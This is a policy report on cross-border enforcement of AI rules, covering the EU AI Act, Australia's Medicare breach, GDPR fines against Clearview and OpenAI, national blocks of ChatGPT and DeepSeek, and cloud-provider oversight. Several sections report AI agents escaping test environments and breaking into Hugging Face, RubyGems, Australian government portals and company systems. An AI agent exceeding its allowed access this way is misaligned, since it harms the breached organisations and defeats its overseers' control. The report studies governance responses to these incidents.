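The total number of recipients is unclear. An AFP report in the New Indian Express gives a figure of "over 30" requests on all subjects, but the Commission has not said which companies received the safety questions, and it is not publicly known whether any Chinese developer did. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said these requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Her description suggests that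 the list was not purely American, but it does not confirm that DeepSeek or any other Chinese company was on it.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a request with that title when the AI Office is investigating an AI system. But if the investigation concerns a general-purpose model, the company can be fined for ignoring a request under Article 91 or for giving a false or incomplete answer.

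In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about the break-ins. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the office found insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin describes. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. It also reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies on 24 November.

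By early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not imposed any fines.

In its first four months, the AI Office got two leading American developers to answer detailed questions. Australia could not have compelled those answers from abroad. But the information still came from the companies. Commission officials told The Indian Express that the companies had also informed the Commission of the main incidents before announcing them.

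The system fails when a company does not report. In May 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI never submitted the report the Act required.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had accessed three organisations' systems during similar tests. An error at a testing partner had connected the models to the real internet, KultureGeek reports. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, according to Soares.

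Commission officials have given different accounts of when the Act applies. In the broadest claim, the Commission told Soares that the duty to reduce systemic risk runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the law can apply "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control and this affects the EU's internal market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* cites another, more cautious official, who says that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model has escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

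If the duties begin with training, the AI Office can ask in advance how a developer isolates a model. If they begin with an escape, the Office can investigate only afterwards, and a developer with poor precautions breaches no duty until a model escapes.

Four members of the European Parliament disagree with the Commission, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They argue that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans unprotected. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less certain. He told Soares that the Act is a product law, built on ideas such as placing on the market, and that using its powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

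The objectors can point to Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. An escape doesn't look like a release, because nobody has supplied the model for use in the course of a commercial activity, even if it has affected someone by breaking into a server.

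The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A court might stretch that phrase to include an accident, which could help the Commission, but its natural meaning is narrower. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data about whether it meets the rules, and OpenAI did not plan to test its models on Hugging Face.

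The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, and they can learn this before training ends. These duties would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before a model's release.

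The two sets of provisions are most consistent if the duties begin when a company sells a model but also cover its earlier development. Once OpenAI sells a model in the EU, the AI Office can ask what happened when the company tested it, and can treat an escape as evidence of poor risk assessment. Bloomberg's sources similarly say the planned cases concern a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research.

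The Commission's power over a model therefore depends heavily on whether and when the model goes on sale. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exclusion for activity before release would not cover OpenAI's later tests of it. The Commission can at least examine tests retrospectively if the company later sells the model, but the Act gives it very little power over a model that the company keeps to itself.

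The reporting duty may be narrower than the Commission would like, even for a released model. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that exposes some data but damages nothing might not qualify.

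The code of practice may offer regulators a safer option. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that they check whether companies keep the promises they made in it. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to report cyber incidents, reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when the risks are no longer acceptable. Pandit also points out a weakness in the power to restrict a model, since the developer can say it has shut that model down and is using another.

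The effects principle would probably let the EU regulate tests abroad that cause substantial harm in Europe. It is unclear whether the EU has done so in this Act, and the legislators seem to have the stronger argument on unreleased models. The Commission also did not yet have all the facts it needed, since it had to ask whether the incidents affected European organisations.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

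Much of this uncertainty comes from the Act's focus on models and the moment of their release. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that lawmakers regulate the companies that develop frontier AI. They wrote about American law, and Ball later joined the White House's science and technology office.

One weakness of computing thresholds is that training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by spending more time on a problem, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training had almost certainly used less computation than the threshold in a prominent Californian bill. The EU Act's threshold is ten times lower than California's, so it covers more models, but it still relies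 on the same rough measure.

Their more important point for this dispute is that some risks do not belong to any single model. A developer may fail to guard a secret training method, hire a saboteur, or use an unreleased model internally. Several models may be dangerous together even if none is dangerous alone. A sound financial product can likewise become risky overnight when the bank's own controls fail, so American law regulates many banks and insurers as companies.

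The sample law would regulate any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. The developer might then have to regularly disclose any dangerous capabilities it had found in models it was training, storing or using, whether or not it intended to sell them. This requirement would not depend on when one model ended and the next began.

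Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two main objections. The first is that a developer might split its spending among several companies to stay below the limit. They reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and that with so few frontier developers the trick would be obvious. The second, which they find harder to answer, is that dangerous capabilities will spread to cheaper models from smaller companies. They say the largest developers would still need special attention, but admit they have no very good plan for the rest.

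A rule of this kind would close much of the gap for companies such as OpenAI. The AI Office could ask about the security of a test on the day it took place, without showing that the company had sold the model or that the model had escaped. For this to work, the EU would have to narrow the exclusion in Article 2(8).

It would still need a connection with each company. The EU mostly cannot rely on a developer's nationality, as an American regulator can. The simplest solution would be to cover any large developer that sells at least one model in the EU and apply the duties to all its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a similar combination, in which training one large model would bring a whole company under regulation.

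Even this rule would not cover a developer that sold nothing in Europe, unless the EU based its jurisdiction on the effects of the developer's accidents. Compliance with a duty to disclose a test in California would be no easier to verify than compliance with the present duties, but the change would settle what the AI Office is entitled to ask.

### Whether the AI Office can use its powers

The AI Office can request information with little effort, but checking the answer may take people who can test a frontier model and recognise when a developer's own tests were poor. Stan reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, and AFP puts the whole office at around 125. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, gave slightly higher figures in June, with 40 people working on AI safety. The figures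 probably differ in date or definition, but they all show a small team.

The office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert that allows the Commission to request information, evaluate a model or ask for measures (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. Its members add knowledge that the office would find hard to hire, but most have jobs elsewhere, so they cannot replace full-time investigators.

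This is probably enough for a few well-chosen cases, but it would not let the office evaluate every important model before each release, especially as developers release updates every few months. Benifei and Pandit both told AFP that the office needs many more people and more technical expertise.

Staff numbers may matter less than political will. An EU official admitted to AFP that the bloc may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on American technology. The EU also waited months for access to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export orders.

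### Whether European rules change practice elsewhere

The EU hopes its rules will influence developers beyond its borders. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect. A company that has to meet strict European rules may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two versions of its business. Foreign governments then have little need to adopt the same rules, though they sometimes do.

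Bradford gives several conditions for this. The market must be too large to give up, and the regulator must have the capacity and the will to enforce strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to consumers, who, unlike investors, stay where they are. Treating Europe separately must also be costly for the company.

The AI Act meets some of these conditions better than others. The EU has about 450 million people, and few developers would choose to give up that market. The EU's capacity and will are more doubtful, for the reasons above. European customers cannot move to escape the rules, but developers already train and test their models mostly outside the EU.

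Some rules are easier than others for a company to apply only in Europe. A developer normally trains one model for the whole world, so testing it for dangerous capabilities or protecting it better against theft benefits users everywhere. If the AI Office made OpenAI isolate its test environments more securely, OpenAI would be unlikely to do so only for the models it meant to sell in Europe, so the change would also protect Australians without any effort by Australia.

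Other changes are easy to limit to one region. A company can add a warning, switch off a feature or block a model for European users, and leave the service unchanged elsewhere. In 2024, for example, Meta released new models that could process images in other countries but withheld them from the EU. It blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, and data protection law seems to have been a larger concern than the AI Act.

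There is little evidence yet that the Act has changed how developers build or test models worldwide. The best evidence is that companies have signed the code of practice, because a company's promise to reassess risks after a serious incident applies to the whole company. But OpenAI signed the code and did not report the RubyGems incident. Regnier says the rules have already forced developers to give information to regulators, though he declined to give details.

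Any improvement after the summer's break-ins will also be hard to attribute to the EU, because OpenAI and Anthropic had their own reasons to tighten their tests, including the embarrassment of having attacked other companies. Their replies to the Commission may explain what they changed and why, but the Commission has not published them.

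## Enforcing against a company abroad: evidence, fines, blocking and withdrawal

The European Commission can question OpenAI about its tests because the AI Act gives it that power and OpenAI wants to keep its European customers. Australia had no such law when an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare statistics portal, and its market is much smaller. It had to pursue an ordinary enforcement case, as most countries would. In such a case, a regulator first has to learn of the harm and obtain evidence. It can then make an order, try to collect a fine and, if the company still refuses, block the service.

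| Step | What the regulator needs inside its territory | What stays out of reach if the company is abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the harm | The victim's computers and logs, or somebody who complains | Accidents that only the developer has noticed |
| Obtaining evidence | Staff who can open the company's records | The model, the developer's own logs and the engineers |
| Making an order | People, data or conduct that connect the company with the country | Very little, though the company may contest the connection for years |
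| Collecting a fine | Bank accounts, property, or customers who owe the company money | The company's money elsewhere |
| Blocking the service | App stores, network operators and banks that must obey local orders | Whatever the company does outside the country |

### Learning of the Medicare breach

The break-in happened on 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public products. According to Information Age, it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence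 that the agent saw patient records or kept its access.

The Australian government did not detect the breach of a server it ran itself, and its investigation will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the breach only in August, while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs after its models had attacked Hugging Face. It then waited another four weeks, until 10 September, to email the government. Kwon later said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first.

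Once officials had read the email, they could do a good deal without OpenAI because they controlled the affected server. By 15 September their own testers had confirmed the weakness, and they took the portal offline that evening. They also searched the server's logs to check whether the agent had done more than the company admitted.

Australia had less control over how the news came out. On 18 September a ministerial aide worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government did. The security chief at Services Australia said he would ask the company to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. A briefing for the minister that day described the breach as "low impact", with no regulatory implications. Prime Minister Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

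### What Australia could compel

The government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. Investigators could examine Australian servers and question OpenAI's staff in Australia. But a hacked server's logs record only what the agent did there. The agent's instructions and the records of its reasoning and its attempts on other sites were in OpenAI's own files.

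This made it hard to establish how many sites were affected. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agents' contact with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal". Information Age reported that by the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state sites. Australia could compare such statements with its own logs, but those logs had not alerted anyone in June.

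In a criminal investigation, Australia could also seek the files through two agreements with the United States, both of which depend on American consent. Under a treaty on legal assistance, American authorities can collect evidence at Australia's request. A newer agreement, in force since 2024, lets Australian investigators send some orders for electronic data directly to American service providers. However, it bars orders that target American persons, including companies, so it would probably not cover OpenAI's own records.

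The hearing on 6 October also depended on OpenAI's willingness to take part, because an Australian parliamentary summons has no legal force in San Francisco. Kwon apologised and told the committee that the company had been trying to find a standard for its "voluntary actions", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests and would notify victims even before it fully understood an incident. It had recently told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

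OpenAI also promised to review its agents' tests back to November 2025, The Straits Times reports. Few regulators could repeat that review even with the files. The company was searching about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 specialised processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

In October the government was still considering whether the hack had broken Australian law, and no prosecution or fine seems to have followed. A prosecutor would usually have to prove intent for a computer-crime offence, and OpenAI says the breach was an accident. The main consequence so far is the plan for an AI safety law in 2027.

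A duty to report incidents would have helped in this case, because Australia could have penalised the four-week delay as soon as it learned of it. Such a duty would help less with a breach that the company never reports and the victim never notices. The EU already has one, and OpenAI still did not report the RubyGems incident.

### Years of argument over jurisdiction

Data protection law provides the longest record of orders against foreign technology companies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it or monitor their behaviour. Britain kept almost the same law after leaving the EU.

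Clearview AI, an American firm, has tested that law more than any other company. It collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces and security agencies a tool that uses one picture of a person to find others. It claims to have more than 60 billion photographs, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group. Most of the people in them are not its customers and may never have heard of it.

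Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete its data on British residents, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 a tribunal found that the Commissioner had no power to act. The tribunal accepted that the company's activities had a sufficient territorial link with Britain but held that they were not of a kind the law covered, according to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*.

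The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. The official summary of *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) gives the main reasons. Monitoring behaviour can include automatically collecting and sorting pictures for someone else to use later, even if no human is watching. The law also covers a company whose data processing relates to its clients' monitoring. A private company is not exempt merely because those clients are foreign police forces.

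Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it over three days from 19 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, the company argues that the law applies only to those who do the monitoring themselves, and that the order to delete data would put it out of business. Its lawyer said that 190 of its 236 clients were police, federal investigative or military bodies. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the Commissioner, replied that only governments can claim the protection Clearview wants for this work.

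The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If the Commissioner wins, the case goes back to the lower tribunal, which still has to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was right. Both sides have spent more than four years on the preliminary question of jurisdiction.

An AI developer with British subscribers would find it harder to contest jurisdiction, because selling to people in Britain is itself a connection to the country. The Medicare breach is more like the Clearview case. The harm came from what a company did online from abroad, and would have been the same if OpenAI had had no Australian customers.

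A Canadian court has gone further than the British ones. In February 2026 British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld a 2021 order that Clearview stop collecting images of the province's residents and delete those it had. It held that the company's online activities had a "real and substantial connection" to the province (Hung, 2026, *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information And Privacy Commissioner)*). Clearview said it could not pick out British Columbians among its images. But the court noted that the company had accepted similar limits for Illinois residents after a lawsuit there (Biometric Update, *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law*), so it could evidently pick out residents of one place when a court in its own country was involved.

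### Why so few fines reach the regulator

Clearview fought the British fine but ignored the others in Europe. France fined it €20 million in October 2022. The company sent no proof that it had obeyed the accompanying order, so France added €5.2 million in 2023, according to IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*. Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million. In May 2024 the Netherlands decided to fine it €30.5 million and found that it had not appointed a legally required EU representative, according to EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*.

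These fines total about €96 million. noyb says Clearview neither challenged nor obeyed the decisions, and that the authorities found no way to enforce them in the United States. Clearview's head at the time said the company had no customers or premises in France, according to Fortune (2024). Tech Monitor reports that Clearview called the Dutch decision "unenforceable", and so far that has proved accurate.

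European authorities have since looked for people they might be able to reach. The Dutch regulator said it would investigate whether Clearview's managers were personally liable, and warned Dutch organisations that using the service would break the law. noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against the company and its managers. A conviction would matter mainly to executives who travel to Europe, but it could worry them more than a fine nobody can collect.

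Fines can be slow to collect even when a company has assets nearby. Google, Meta and TikTok all have large operations in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission handles many of the biggest cases. Over six years it imposed €4.04 billion in fines and received €20 million, or about 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) puts the total at about €4.5 billion by September, with barely €20 million paid.

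Ireland's problem is delay, because the commission cannot legally collect a fine until a court has confirmed it, and the companies have appealed in most cases. The commission says it considers none of the fines uncollectable. Ireland may eventually collect the money, but France is unlikely to collect from Clearview unless an American court helps.

Courts can also cancel fines. According to PPC Land, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon in March 2026, although it agreed that the company had broken the law.

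Within days of that ruling, a court in Rome annulled the €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had imposed on OpenAI in November 2024 over ChatGPT. According to the judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), the Garante alleged that OpenAI had not notified it of a data leak in March 2023 or shown a legal basis for training its models on personal data. It also objected to OpenAI's privacy policy, lack of age checks and failure to run a public information campaign.

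The court did not rule on the merits of most of these complaints. Under the GDPR, one national authority leads a cross-border case against a company with an establishment in the EU. The Garante opened its proceedings in January 2024, but on 15 February Ireland formally recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment. The court held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland, as Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy* explains. The court had already suspended the fine in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

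When OpenAI opened an Irish office, it put people and assets within the EU's reach, but it also took the case away from the national regulator that had pursued it hardest. Every EU authority can fine a company with no European office, such as Clearview, but the company can ignore the fines. The AI Act avoids part of this problem by making the Commission the only supervisor of general-purpose models.

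### Blocking ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy achieved more against OpenAI with its earlier order than with the fine. On 30 March 2023 the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI had no European office at the time and could have ignored the order, but it blocked Italian users itself. It restored ChatGPT on 28 April, after making changes that included letting users opt out of having their data used for training.

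*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the interruption and then recovered. Data on internet searches and on the use of Tor, an anonymity network, suggest that many people had found ways around the block. Doing so required only software that made a connection seem to come from another country.

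This limits how much a block can reduce risk. A block can remove most ordinary customers and the revenue they bring, which is what the company cares about, but it is much less likely to stop a skilled user who wants to misuse a model.

Italy faced a harder case in January 2025, when the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer insufficient and on 30 January ordered the Chinese companies behind the service to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

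The app's disappearance prevented new downloads but did not remove copies from phones or delete data already in China. It also could not affect copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models on other companies' servers. The Garante does not appear to have lifted its order. But DeepSeek later dealt with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can invent facts.

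DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. It appointed a local representative in February 2025 and acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. On 15 February it suspended new downloads, as the country's Personal Information Protection Commission had recommended. People who already had the app could still use it, and the website stayed open, so the commission advised them not to enter personal information.

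In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. Some of what users typed had gone to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending that text on 10 April, and the commission told it to delete what it had already sent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

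The commission therefore changed a Chinese company's practice in about ten weeks without collecting a fine, but it could not easily verify from Seoul that the affiliate had deleted every copy. The company carried out the suspension itself, as OpenAI did in Italy. If a company refuses to cooperate at all, the state has to impose the block and may face retaliation from the company's home government.

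Even a perfect block on ChatGPT in Australia would not have protected Medicare, because the agent was not serving an Australian customer and reached the portal over the ordinary internet. To prevent another such breach by blocking, Australia would have to keep OpenAI's agents off its government websites, which is a computer security problem. Blocking ChatGPT would help only as a threat to OpenAI's sales.

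### When a developer complies and when it leaves

The strength of that threat depends on how much the market is worth. *AI Regulation: Competition, Arbitrage and Regulatory Capture* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes how governments write rules to promote their own interests and companies respond strategically. If rules differ, a company can move its activities to a more lenient country (regulatory arbitrage), but the differences also split the market and make it more expensive to serve. It predicts that groups of countries with similar interests will agree on common rules, though competition over AI will push them apart.

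An invented example shows how the size of a market affects whether a company complies. Osprey, an AI developer, has a worldwide turnover of $40 billion and keeps 40% of each sale after the direct costs of providing the service. Complying with a new safety rule would cost it $0.3 billion a year, however many customers the rule covers. If Osprey refuses, the state will block its service.

- A state with 20% of Osprey's sales accounts for $8 billion of turnover and $3.2 billion of margin. Osprey pays the $0.3 billion and stays.
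- A state with 1% of sales accounts for $0.4 billion of turnover and $0.16 billion of margin. Compliance would cost almost twice that, so Osprey leaves.
- Five states of that size with one common rule put $0.8 billion of margin at stake. Osprey complies once for all of them and keeps $0.5 billion.

The break-even point is just under 2% of worldwide sales. If the five small states wrote five different rules, each costing Osprey $0.3 billion, the total would be $1.5 billion and Osprey would leave all five. A small state can also copy a large state's rule. If Osprey already follows that rule in the state with 20% of its sales, following it in one more country costs almost nothing, so $0.16 billion is enough to keep the company there.

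As with Corvid in Norland, a bigger fine does little to help the small state, because Osprey can leave without paying and lose only $0.16 billion a year. The state can collect more than that only if it can seize Osprey's assets or another country's courts will enforce the fine.

Suppose Osprey owns a data centre worth $0.5 billion in the small state. If it breaks the rule and then leaves, the state can seize the building, and Osprey's first-year loss rises to $0.66 billion. But Osprey could sell the data centre before the rule takes effect and leave without breaking it. Local assets are therefore most useful for punishing something that has already happened, like the breach at Medicare. They will not keep a company in a market where it expects to lose money.

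The calculation also assumes that the state is willing to carry out its threat. Osprey would lose $3.2 billion in the large state, but people and businesses there would also lose a service they rely on. If Osprey thinks the government will back down, it may refuse to comply even though compliance is cheap.

### Delays and departures so far

In large markets, companies have mostly delayed products rather than withdrawn them. Google left the EU out when it opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023, then released it there in July after discussions with the Irish regulator. In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back several AI features from the EU, citing competition law, but many of them arrived the following spring. Also in June 2024, Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish regulator objected to its plan to train models on users' posts, and it launched a more limited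 version in March 2025.

All three companies eventually came to the EU, as the calculation predicts for a market of that size. The delays may also have been a form of bargaining. By withholding a product for a few months, a company shows voters what they might lose under strict rules, and it gives up much less revenue than it would by leaving for good. The companies' explanations are therefore weak evidence of what compliance costs.

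When OpenAI returned to Italy in 2023, its sales there alone would have given it little reason to redesign anything for the country. The company later said that the €15 million fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, according to ThePrint, which implies revenue of somewhat more than €750,000.

The company probably expected the market to grow, and it had reason to fear that other European regulators would follow the Garante. The changes were also fairly cheap because they were largely to notices, forms and settings. A company deciding whether to stay considers several years of future sales and the example it sets for other countries, so one year's profit from a small state can understate that state's influence.

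Few leading AI developers have clearly left a small country because of its safety rules, so small countries may have more leverage than the Osprey example suggests. But few of them have yet imposed a rule that costs a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps because they expect the developer would leave. Australia's plan for independent checks of models could be an early test of this leverage. The plan would be more likely to succeed if Australia accepted the same tests and documents as the EU, because each extra check would then cost OpenAI little.

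Clearview left Canada in 2020, while privacy commissioners were investigating its work for the national police. It gave up the police contract but kept its photographs of Canadians. When British Columbia won its case on appeal in February 2026, the company had little business left in Canada to lose.

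## Cloud providers as a point of control

A regulator that has no power over a foreign developer may have power over the company that rents it computers. Compute providers, most of them cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, run the data-centre hardware on which developers train and serve their models. They meter each customer's use for billing and can suspend an account remotely.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should use cloud providers as intermediaries. Frontier training needs tens of thousands of specialised chips in large clusters, and few companies can afford to build them. A regulator would therefore deal with a handful of providers, each of which may serve several developers. Governments already use airlines and banks similarly, requiring them to check identities, keep records and turn some customers away.

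### What a provider can do without reading the data

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for a cloud provider. The table shows what the provider can do in each role without looking at the customer's code, training data or model.

| Role | What the provider can see or do | What it cannot see or do |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Guard the building, keep customers' work separate, update hardware, run firewalls | Make up for careless security by the developer; reliably keep out a hostile state's best hackers |
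| Record keeping | Store names, payment details, connection addresses, chips rented and hours used | Record what data went into a model or what instructions it received |
| Verifying | Check identities, estimate the amount of computation, often tell training from everyday use | Confirm which model, data set or safety test the customer ran |
| Enforcing | Refuse, slow down or suspend a customer | Pick out one dangerous model among several that the customer runs |

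The amount of computation is the easiest thing to verify. A provider can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed that customers usually achieve, and the rental time. Suppose a customer rents 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 34% of that.

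40,000 × 10^15 × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.06 × 10^26 operations

That just passes 10^26 operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. Heim and colleagues more cautiously estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s to reach that level. Either way, the provider needs only its billing records to do the calculation. But the result is an upper limit on the computation used to train any one model, because the customer may have trained several small models or left some chips idle.

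Distinguishing training from other work takes more evidence. During training, the chips run at a fairly constant load, exchange a great deal of data with each other and have little contact with the internet. Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns, and one program identified the type of AI model with 95% accuracy on a research data set. Real customers' workloads are more varied, however. Even with a 5% error rate, a provider that checked 1,000 large jobs, ten of which were frontier training runs, might wrongly flag about 50 of the others. A regulator would need to ask questions before acting.

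A customer can also disguise its work, for example by using the chips inefficiently, but the added cost may be too great for a training run that already costs tens of millions of dollars. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask large customers to declare what they are doing, then check whether the pattern of use matches what they declared.

A declaration might have helped before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had told its cloud provider that the test environment was isolated, traffic to the outside world would have been a warning. A declaration would have helped less with the agent that broke into the Medicare portal if that agent was allowed to use the web. The provider's records could show when the machines ran and how much data left them, but not what OpenAI had asked the agent to do.

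A provider may eventually be able to confirm more. Some chips have a sealed area that can produce trustworthy evidence of which program ran, without revealing the program's data. A developer could use this technique, called confidential computing, to prove to a regulator that it had run a particular safety test. In 2024 nobody had fully validated the method for this purpose. It can also prevent the provider from looking at the customer's data, even if a government orders it to.

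Cloud providers can already suspend services to a customer over how it uses them. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's content, but it acted only after journalists had identified which customer to examine.

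### Know-your-customer rules

Banks have to find out who their customers are, so that criminals cannot move money anonymously. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for American compute providers. It would apply to customers whose total use reached roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, so the duty would have affected only a handful of models.

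Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would check the customer's registration, directors and ultimate owners, and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would report customers that showed any of the risks on a government list, such as unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider would cut off access if it had not finished its checks when the customer reached 100%.

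They expected to revise the threshold regularly. Training runs were growing, so a fixed threshold would cover more and more developers. Better methods would also let developers build equally capable models with less computation.

The history of banking rules shows two ways such a scheme can fail. American regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Some customers also split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit.

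Heim and colleagues think a frontier developer would find it hard to split its work in this way. If the threshold is just above what current models need, and the next generation needs ten times as much, the developer would have to use more than ten providers. Few providers have enough chips, and the work would be slow and awkward to coordinate. The argument is good as long as capability depends mainly on training computation. But as OpenAI's o1 showed, a model can also give better answers by computing for longer, and Egan and Heim left that kind of use out of their proposal.

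The US government took up part of the idea. According to BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, the 2023 executive order directed the department to make cloud providers keep records on foreigners who train certain large models. That order built on a 2021 order about hackers' use of the cloud, and in January 2024 BIS proposed a rule to carry out both. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to identify and monitor customers and report to the government.

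The rule does not appear to have taken effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, still listed it as a proposal in a version based on a March 2025 document. President Trump had revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. Even in force, the rule would have covered foreign customers such as Mistral but not American ones such as OpenAI.

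### Renting chips that a company cannot buy

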